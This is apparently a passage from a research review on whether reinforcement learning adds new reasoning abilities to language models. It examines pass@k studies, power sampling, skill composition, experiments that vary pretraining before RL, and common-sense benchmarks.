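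The base model overtakes its RL-trained versions less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues trained one base model with six RL algorithms, three of the resulting models matched or slightly beat it at 256 attempts on new problems from the same source as the training data. On the MATH500 benchmark, all six slightly beat it, scoring 96.4–97.4% against 96.2%. These differences are tiny, so RL is better described as adding little or no coverage than as reducing it.

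Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, provides a check on the method. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. So pass@k can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities, which the RL runs in this study mostly didn't do. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

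Even if RL only draws out abilities the base model already has, it could have drawn out much more. With every algorithm, the RL model's score on the new problems with one attempt was more than 40 points below its base model's score with 256 attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the right answer 64% of the time, and a language model can guess better than that. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of the six AIME problems that the researchers could judge clearly. Its correct answers are therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but the AIME sample is very small.

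Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more broadly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter AI model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

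The base model caught up by the usual measure, but by the stricter one the RL version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. RL made less difference on two easier benchmarks, because the base model soon found sound solutions too, and it made no difference on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think this is because Minerva includes physics and free-form answers, while the RL training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

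Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers could improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. Then 18% of all attempts reach the right answer through sound reasoning and 8% reach it through flawed reasoning, so 69% of the rewarded attempts contain sound reasoning. Reinforcing the rewarded attempts makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails if flawed reasoning is rewarded just as often, as the cache trick would be in the shop's speed test. Wen and colleagues accept that this can happen.

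Even in mathematics, the reward left many reasoning errors in place. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still used flawed reasoning.

The study by Wen and colleagues weakens the case that RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, but doesn't overturn it. The study covers one main pair of models, and its AI judge had learned from an RL-trained model, so it may have favoured that style of writing. A lead that lasts to 1,024 attempts also doesn't show that the base model lacks sound solutions, since they may just be rare. Guessing can't easily explain why base models caught up with RL-trained models in programming, where a solution must pass a whole set of tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another RL-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, that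 kept its lead on recent programming problems, so the evidence from code is also mixed.

### Gains without training

If RL only makes a model's most likely replies more likely, changing how the base model picks its words should produce the same gains. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of every complete reply to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one reply has probability 0.4 and three others have 0.2 each, the first reply's probability rises to 0.84.

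The more common way to favour likely words is to lower the sampling temperature, which applies the same kind of sharpening to one token at a time. This can steer the model away from the best reply. If the three weaker replies all begin with the same word, that word has probability 0.6, and sharpening it to the fourth power makes the model choose it 84% of the time, even though the best single reply begins differently. Power sampling avoids this by sharpening the probabilities of whole replies. There are too many possible replies to list, so the program approximates. It writes a passage, goes back to a random point, rewrites from there, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but needs no training or answer checker.

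The table gives Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The RL version trained only on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

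On MATH500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from RL, and lowering the temperature recovered two thirds. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from choosing unlikely words less often. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster than power sampling.

Sharpening is much less effective on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base. RL had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token. On MATH500, with three pairs of models, it recovered only 18–27% of the gain from RL.

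Some of the disagreement arises because Zhang and colleagues measured RL's gain over a base model that they sampled at a fairly low temperature. If we measure from the low-temperature scores in the table, Karan and Du's 87% drops to about 61%. That is still far above 27%, and differences in the models and the RL training may account for the rest of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that made the RL model better. They generated text with the base model, but used the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% on its own.

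The RL model also wrote "Wait" nearly six times per reply, while the base model hardly used it. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the base model's score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the word only helps at the right moment. In one successful solution, it came just after a total and was followed by a check for double counting, a little like the engineer who hesitates over an 11-millisecond average. That comparison is limited, because three quarters of the replaced tokens in the solutions they examined were ordinary changes of wording. Still, the result fits the idea that RL can teach a model when to use what it knows.

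Their experiment also makes pass@k harder to interpret. At 256 attempts the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, which suggests that RL only drew out abilities the base model already had. But the mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is probably not due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. So some of what RL taught was useful for solving more problems, and the RL model's lack of variety may have hidden this. Zhang and colleagues add that the result doesn't prove RL created reasoning that the base model could never produce.

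### Longer chains and new combinations

The argument that RL creates new abilities rests mainly on problems with several steps. A model that rarely completes a long chain of steps can still practise each step separately, which gets around the exploration problem. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles from four algebraic systems with unusual notation, so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. In one system, each state is three letters, and two states are combined by adding the letters in each position, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C therefore gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with RL on one-step puzzles only, then tested them on puzzles with two to five steps.

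Gains on single steps compound over a chain, so raising each step's success rate from 30% to 70% raises the chance of solving a five-step puzzle from 0.24% to 17%. Wang and colleagues treated a puzzle as unsolvable if the starting model failed all 128 attempts. After RL, the models solved 22.6% of these puzzles at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

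Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability. But whether a problem counts as "unsolvable" depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. With more attempts, some of the same results would count as elicitation rather than a new capability. Most of the starting models had also been through instruction training, so they weren't base models. After RL, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single steps they had previously done well.

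Repeating one operation is also an easy kind of combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown puzzle, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (2 + 5) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 2 + (3 × (4 + 5)).

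Other experiments suggest that a model needs some practice at combining skills before RL can improve that ability. Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but *Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chains of algebra problems. RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but nearly always failed when a problem needed both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

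Training directly on combined tasks works better than training on each task separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74% on three-part problems, compared with 46% after RL on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. This is a difficulty for automating engineering, because the most useful practice would then be on whole pieces of work, where success is rarest and each attempt uses the most resources.

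*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests whether a model can combine remembered facts with facts in the text it is reading, which is probably the combination of skills closest to common sense. In two small Qwen models, this ability began to appear during supervised training on the two separate skills, before any RL. So RL doesn't account for every combination of skills in a trained model.

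### New attention heads

New abilities might also show up as changes inside the network. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that contributed to mathematical reasoning in a trained model but not in the original. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Supervised training on worked solutions produced many such heads, and most of them lasted. In a Qwen model, RL produced only a few, which came and went as the reward rose and fell. RL produced more in a Llama model, perhaps because it was weaker at mathematics to begin with.

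The study is weak evidence that RL creates abilities. Its authors conclude that RL mainly makes better use of existing pathways. It is also unclear how much the new heads matter. Switching off several of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%, but doing the same in a 7-billion-parameter model raised its AIME 2024 score from 40% to 53%. Each set has 30 problems, so the scores changed by three and four problems. Both models were trained by distillation, so these results provide little evidence about heads that appear under RL.

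### Transfer beyond the training domain

Testing the claim that RL adds little outside its training domain requires a different experiment, training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on others. Wei and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest in any of these comparisons, and reported gains on five other kinds of task after RL on software repair alone. They also trained a second copy with supervised examples of software repair, general coding and conversation.

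| Task | Before | Supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, looser answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

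The detailed scores show only modest transfer, less than the summary suggests. Library use didn't improve. The gain in mathematics shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8 once the scoring allows a second answer format, so most of it came from following instructions about answer format. The largest remaining gain is in predicting what a program does, which is close to the training task, and supervised training achieved almost the same gain. Scores for general knowledge barely changed. RL did have the advantage of avoiding the losses that supervised training caused on other tasks.

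The reward in this experiment may matter more for judgment than the transfer does. Wei and colleagues scored each proposed repair from 0 to 1 by how closely its text resembled the change the project's developers had accepted, rather than by running tests. An accepted change reflects someone's decision about what to alter and what to leave alone, so a reward like this could teach a model a little of that judgment without anyone writing a test for it. The measure is crude, though, because it can give a lower score to a different repair that works just as well, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

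Karan and Du's results show how easily transfer can look larger than it is. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's programming score from 32.9% to 53.7%, but lowering the temperature without any training raised it to 51.2%, so better sampling could explain all but 2.5 points of the gain. The same kind of training lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. A convincing transfer study would have to compare the RL model with a well-sampled version of the model it started from, and check that the gain isn't just better formatting.

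### What checked answers leave out

Measuring pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct attempt, such as a test suite for a programming exercise. If a model reviews the shop's speed test 100 times and notices the repeated query once, somebody still has to pick that review out from the other 99. Where no checker exists, the single-attempt score is the one that matters. Raising that score from 1% to 48% would make the model a far more useful reviewer, even if researchers called the improvement elicitation.

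The loss of coverage could matter too. In the worked example, the RL model fails every attempt at a fifth of the problems. If the lost problems were unusual ones, that would be a serious defect in common sense, because people need common sense most when something unexpected happens. None of these studies tests whether RL tends to reduce performance on unusual cases in everyday situations.

A mathematics problem also comes with a clear question and everything needed to answer it, and the engineer had neither. Her decisive step was to open a test that had passed, which no one had asked her to do. Making each step of a calculation more reliable, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, wouldn't help a model that would never open the test. The finding about well-timed checks is more relevant, but it comes from one small model solving competition problems.

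The benchmarks nearest to everyday life don't test common sense either. MMLU consists of exam-style questions, and AlpacaEval records which of two replies an AI judge prefers, on requests such as film reviews and emails. A model could do well on both and still approve the faulty speed test. Most of these RL runs also used only mathematics or only code, so their weak transfer is poor evidence of what would happen if a developer rewarded a model across hundreds of kinds of work.

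## Experiments that vary pretraining and then apply reinforcement learning

A before-and-after comparison keeps pretraining fixed, so it can't show whether RL would have achieved more with a better base model. To find out, researchers have to pretrain models to different degrees, give each the same RL and compare the results. Suppose two base models score 10% and 20% on a test. If RL takes them to 30% and 40%, it adds the same amount regardless of pretraining. If both end up at 50%, RL can make up for weak pretraining, which would count against the idea that pretraining sets the limit. If they reach 30% and 60%, RL works better after more pretraining.

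### From human chess games to puzzles

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran this experiment with chess, a game that small models can learn and a program can check move by move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games, using up to about 52 billion tokens.

The models were then fine-tuned on synthetic reasoning. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue, and a chess engine picked the best of them. The models learned to write out the alternatives and then choose the best one, using only chess moves and no words.

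Finally, Shen and colleagues trained the models on puzzles with RL. Each puzzle has one correct line of play, and a model earned a reward only if it got every move right. The 36 RL runs covered four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, each pretrained on many different amounts of text.

### How pretraining loss predicts the result of RL

A fairly simple formula fits the scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

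score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the model's pretraining loss on games it has not seen, N its number of parameters, T its number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on RL, in arithmetic operations. When C is 10²⁰, near the top of the range tested, the second term is zero and f(L) is the whole score. The fitted version is roughly

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85 L)

so lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from 14% to 24%, with no change in the RL.

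The other term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation. It also grows with pretraining, but slowly. The paper's abstract describes this growth as linear in pretraining tokens, but the fit is linear in their logarithm, a much weaker relationship. Ten times as much pretraining text raises g by about 1.7 percentage points, and doubling the text raises it by only half a point. Ten times as many parameters raises g by roughly one point.

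In chess, models that start ahead stay ahead after RL, and the gap widens a little. Pretraining loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores before RL. It also seems to affect the highest score a model can reach through RL. Only the 20-million-parameter models had RL runs long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings.

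This supports the view that pretraining limits what RL can achieve, but RL still raised single-attempt scores substantially across the runs. As the total budget grew, so did the best share to spend on RL, which rose from 5% to 32% for the smallest model. Early on, extra pretraining helped more than extra RL, but its benefit later shrank.

The formula predicts individual runs well, with a typical error of about 2 points when Shen and colleagues left a run out of the fit. The error rose to about 5 points when they left out every run of the largest size, so the fit may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

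### Buried moves and stubborn mistakes

Shen and colleagues also measured how RL changed the probability of each legal move in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the fine-tuned model's top three, as the elicitation claim would predict. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In one hard position, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move, and RL eventually made the correct move the most probable.

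Uniform sharpening of the kind Karan and Du achieved by changing how a model samples doesn't account for this. Raising the fine-tuned model's move probabilities to the best single power closed only 17% of the gap between them and the RL model's. Choosing a separate power for each position typically closed about half of the gap.

It is less clear whether the buried moves count as new. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would pick each one about 3% of the time. A model that plays a move at that rate has no visible preference for it. But the move would still turn up at least once in 16 attempts 39% of the time, and in 128 attempts 98% of the time, so by the pass@k standard the model could already find it. RL made the model prefer a move it had played at roughly the chance rate, which falls between sharpening and inventing a move the model could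 never have played.

On hard puzzles, RL also often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model was already likely to make, much like the trap that Barzilai and colleagues described in theory. This helps explain why pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models, and sometimes fell, while pass@1 rose. The same effect would be a serious problem for engineering judgment, because becoming more certain of a bad decision is worse than hesitating over it.

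The written reasoning also improved unevenly. After RL, the models considered more and better alternatives, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

### The check on mathematical text

To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text. They took 14 versions saved during pretraining, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and the same RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the gain from extra RL again grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

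This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of chess. But every version had the same number of parameters, so the check tests the effect of more text, not of a larger model. Most of the text was also about the subject of the test, and the chess models saw nothing but chess. In both cases, more pretraining meant more practice in the domain that RL would later reward. The scale claim is the broader one that a model gets better at situations nobody prepared it for by reading more about everything.

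### When more general text stops helping

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that broader case, because it pretrained on general educational web pages and tested mainly on mathematics. It trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, through four stages: general pretraining, continued pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning on worked solutions, and RL on mathematics problems. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when each model gives its single most likely answer. The "other tasks" cover code, logic, tables and common-sense questions, which the RL did not target.

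| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | Other tasks before RL | Other tasks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 23.8 | 28.2 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

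RL added between 4 and 6 points in mathematics in every row, with no clear trend. This looks like the case where RL adds the same amount regardless of pretraining. It doesn't contradict the chess result, since an effect of half a point per doubling would be too small to detect in five rows.

Extra general text made little difference to the 1-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues estimate that returns fade at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and some scores on the other tasks fell beyond that. Extra parameters helped only when there was enough text. With 80 billion tokens, the larger model was slightly worse at mathematics than the smaller one, but with 160 billion it was 10 points better. On the other tasks, its lead after RL was only 1.4 points, so any improvement in common sense with size barely shows in these averages.

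Continued pretraining on mathematical text had a much larger effect. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model without any continued pretraining solved 6% of a set of grade-school problems. Adding 42 billion tokens of mathematical text, plus 8 billion of general text to limit forgetting, raised this to 21%. Without the mathematical text, RL could make a fine-tuned model worse.

### Scale or the choice of data?

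Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the amount of pretraining fixed and varying the data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) did this with 8-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. One model was pretrained only on general text, mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science. After the same fine-tuning and RL, the model given the most varied mix of worked answers averaged 56.7% on eight benchmarks, while the model given none averaged 37.9%. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, they scored 45% and 12% respectively.

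Both models were the same size and read the same number of tokens, so scale can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may reflect how well each model had learned to answer questions rather than how well it could reason. The finished models scored 73% and 41% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but before any fine-tuning, their averages across MMLU and a harder version of it were only about 7 points apart.

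Akter and colleagues also conclude that later training can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. When they doubled the fine-tuning for the model pretrained without any, its average score rose from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained with some. But that one doubling closed most of the gap between the two models, so the experiment doesn't rule out that further training would close the rest.

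Before fine-tuning, Akter and colleagues also tested the models on four benchmarks of common sense, science questions and reading comprehension. Adding reasoning data raised the average on these from 75.6% to 76.5%, while the mathematics average rose by 20 points. Worked answers about mathematics and code evidently help little on these tests. Scale could therefore matter more for common sense than for mathematics, but some other kind of text might also help, and they didn't try one aimed at practical decisions.

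*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* directly compares the effects of model size and pretraining data, starting from a model with 1 billion parameters pretrained on 50 billion tokens. Increasing the size to 4 billion parameters raised scores on competition mathematics both before and after RL, but the gain from RL stayed about the same. Keeping the model small and adding 10 billion tokens (20% more) of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning made the gain from RL substantially larger.

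The same experiments suggest another reason for the flat pass@16 scores in chess. RL widened the range of problems a model could solve when applied directly to a base model, but RL after fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Shen and colleagues always fine-tuned before RL, so the fine-tuning may explain part of what looks like a limit of RL.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested how much pretraining text about a setting a model needs before RL can carry a skill over to it. The experiment used 100-million-parameter models and artificial arithmetic stories, in which the same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. In pretraining, the models learned long calculations in one setting and saw only the simplest ones in another. RL then trained them on both settings. It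 failed to carry the skill over when the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but succeeded at 1%, even on calculations of 20 steps.

RL also needed practice problems of the right difficulty. It raised pass@128 when the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but not when pretraining had already covered them. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether RL creates abilities, because common benchmarks often resemble pretraining data.

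The 1% threshold is a problem for the scale claim because descriptions of an engineer questioning a suspiciously good result surely make up far less than 1% of the internet. A larger sample of the same internet would contain more of them without raising their share. But the experiment always used 10 billion tokens, so the threshold could instead be a fixed amount, 100 million tokens. A larger training set will eventually supply enough examples if RL needs a certain number of them, but developers will have to change the mixture if it needs a certain share.

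Common sense also requires a model to use the facts it has learned. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in isolation. Small models were trained on every fact individually, but on only some of the facts in worked chains of reasoning, and then tested on whether they could use the remaining facts in a chain. Models trained on a mixture of single facts and worked chains did better than models trained on either alone, and longer chains generally required a larger share of single facts. The experiment did not include RL, but it shows that a model can learn a fact and still need the right training text before it can reason with it.

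The difference between scale and data matters for forecasting because a tenfold larger pretraining run needs more chips, power and money, while a developer can change the text mixture within the same budget. If judgment depends on reading good examples of it, such as design reviews and accounts of failed projects, it could improve faster than pretraining runs grow. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from mathematics.

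### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies pretraining and RL together and then reports how well the models handle everyday situations or decide what to do on a project. Qi and colleagues tested models on common-sense questions after RL, but reported the results only as part of an average with code, logic and tables. The six general benchmarks in *RL Excursions* are the closest to such a test, but the RL there covered only mathematics. Shen and colleagues point out that reasoning in chess is separate from knowledge of the world, which makes chess easy to study but a poor stand-in for common sense.

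A better experiment would pretrain models of several sizes on the same mixture of text, then give copies of each model no RL, a little or a lot. Each model should have its own complete pretraining run. Qi and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run did worse than a model trained fully on the same number of tokens, so using such checkpoints would make small amounts of pretraining look worse than they are. A second set of models would keep the size fixed and change the text, for instance by adding project records. The RL would cover only mathematics and code in one arm and hundreds of kinds of work in another.

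The test would mix new everyday problems with half-finished projects, such as the online shop with its misleading speed test and failing checkout page. The only instruction on each project would be to carry on. For the shop, judges who didn't know which model they were assessing would record whether it opened the speed test, left the search box alone and fixed the checkout. Every model would get the same notes, the same tools and the same brief training in how to answer.

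The results would fit a formula much like the one for chess:

S = a + b·P + c·R + d·P·R

S is the score on these decisions. P and R count tenfold increases in pretraining and RL computation above the smallest amounts tested. If the scale claim is right, b should be clearly positive. If RL adds nothing outside the domains it trains on, c and d should be close to zero in the arm with narrow RL. A positive c would mean RL improves judgment even in the least pretrained model. If c is zero and d is positive, RL helps only models that have had enough pretraining.

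Small models probably couldn't settle this, because they might fail nearly every project decision regardless of training. Small tests would be too imprecise. If models succeed about half the time, the difference between two models' gains from RL has a standard error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of separate decisions each model faces. With 400 decisions, that is 5 points. Detecting a d of 1.7 points, the size of the token effect in chess, would take about 14,000 decisions if the runs were ten times apart in both kinds of computation. If they were a hundred times apart, the effect would be four times as large and about 900 decisions would be enough. In pretraining, a hundredfold difference is roughly that between a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens and one with 80 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion.

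## Common-sense tests across model sizes and training stages

That missing experiment would need a reliable score for common sense. Most existing tests are short quizzes with known answers. They provide some of the best support for the claim that common sense comes from scale, but a model can pass them for reasons that have little to do with common sense. In February 2026, assistants that could solve competition mathematics problems gave wrong answers to a question about a car wash.

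### What the tests ask

The table gives one question of each type. The Alice puzzle and the car-wash question follow the originals, and the others are made up in the style of their tests.

| Test | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd, WinoGrande | The sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide. What was too wide? | The sofa |
| HellaSwag | A man butters two slices of bread, puts cheese between them and lights the stove. Which of four endings comes next? | He lays the sandwich in a pan |
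| PIQA | To keep a screw on the tip of a screwdriver, should you rub the tip on a magnet or a sponge? | A magnet |
| SimpleBench | A waiter puts six full glasses of water on a tray, turns the tray upside down over a lawn, then puts one more full glass on it. How many full glasses are on the tray? | One |
| Alice puzzle | Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? | Five, counting Alice |
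| Car wash | I want to wash my car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Do I walk or drive? | Drive, because the car has to be there |

In the sofa question, changing "wide" to "narrow" changes the answer to "the door", so a model can't succeed just by favoring the more common word. The original Winograd set has 273 questions, and WinoGrande is a larger and harder successor. HellaSwag uses questions selected to be hard for language models and easy for people. According to the research group Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, SimpleBench mixes trick questions with situations that require an understanding of space, time or social cues. In the last three rows, the wording suggests the wrong method, because the numbers suggest arithmetic and the short distance suggests walking.

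### How scores rose with size

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested base models of up to 175 billion parameters. The table shows the largest model's scores, first with only the question in the prompt and then with some solved examples added.

| Test | Guessing | No examples | With examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 50 | 88.3 | 88.6 | a few points higher |
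| WinoGrande | 50 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 94.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 95.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 81.0 | 82.8 | over 10 points higher |

WinoGrande scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, and larger models benefited more from the examples. Scores on PIQA, the test of practical know-how, rose much less with size.

WinoGrande scores also rose slowly with model size in other model families. *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) reports a gain of 5.5% between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which brought the score to 55.5%, barely above guessing. The model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and beat GPT-3 by 2.8 points without examples in the prompt. At that rate, matching people would take a model about 4,000 times larger. But parameters are only one part of scale, and scores rose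 faster than that. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande and 95.3% on HellaSwag, where it was about level with people.

HellaSwag is therefore saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from each other. Winograd was nearly saturated in 2020.

### Cues, contamination and wording

A high score can come from flaws in the test. If people wrote the correct endings and a program wrote the wrong ones, a model might pick the right ending by its style. To check for this, researchers hide the question and show only the answers. A model that still scores well above chance must be using cues in the answers. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) controlled for such surface cues and for scoring choices unrelated to common sense, and concluded that neither larger models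 nor examples in the prompt were enough to reach human-level performance. The models it tested are now old, but surface cues are a problem for any multiple-choice test.

Contamination, where test questions appear in the training text, is a particular problem for the claim that common sense comes from scale, because larger models memorize more. The GPT-3 researchers found some Winograd questions in their training data, though the effect on the score seemed small. They also marked the PIQA result as possibly contaminated.

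Scores can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked models the Alice puzzle with different numbers of brothers and sisters. The answer is always one more than Alice's number of sisters. Over 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. It's hard to treat either result alone as a measure of GPT-4's common sense.

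The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The models could answer those, so they could work out the family relationships and do the addition. Where a model did badly, its wrong answers were mostly the same number, so taking the most common of many answers didn't help.

Small models almost never answered correctly, while the largest models of 2024 did so much more often, usually with sound reasoning. But the large models were still erratic, and so were the early reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini on versions of the puzzle.

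### The same models before and after post-training

Researchers can separate the effects of training stages by giving the same questions to a base model and to the versions developed from it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) did this for nearly 30 pairs of models. It counted both the answers that went from right to wrong, which it calls forgetting, and those that went from wrong to right, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

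Some answers change only because the model is guessing. If each question has k options, and accuracy is a before training and b after, they estimate the share of answers that change in each direction by luck as

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

and subtract it from both counts. On a two-option test with 80% accuracy both times, this removes 4% of the questions. The estimate treats guessing before and after training as unrelated. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, luck would change 10% in each direction, so some of the measured forgetting may still be luck. The net change doesn't have this problem, because the correction takes the same amount from both counts. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which looks for results that agree across repeated runs, and found the same trends.

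Their common-sense group combines PIQA with CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table shows how training Qwen2.5 base models to follow instructions affected their scores. The scores estimate the percentage of questions a model answers correctly without guessing.

| Parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
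| 3 billion | 64.2 | 69.2 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 7 billion | 60.8 | 76.9 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| 14 billion | 75.8 | 82.1 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 32 billion | 79.5 | 84.6 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

Going from 3 to 32 billion parameters added about 15 points, both before and after instruction tuning. Tuning added 5 or 6 points at three of the four sizes. It added 16 points at 7 billion parameters, but that base model had scored below the smaller one, so the test may have understated its knowledge. Harmon and colleagues think the gains from tuning mostly reflect better use of existing knowledge, since base models often need carefully written prompts.

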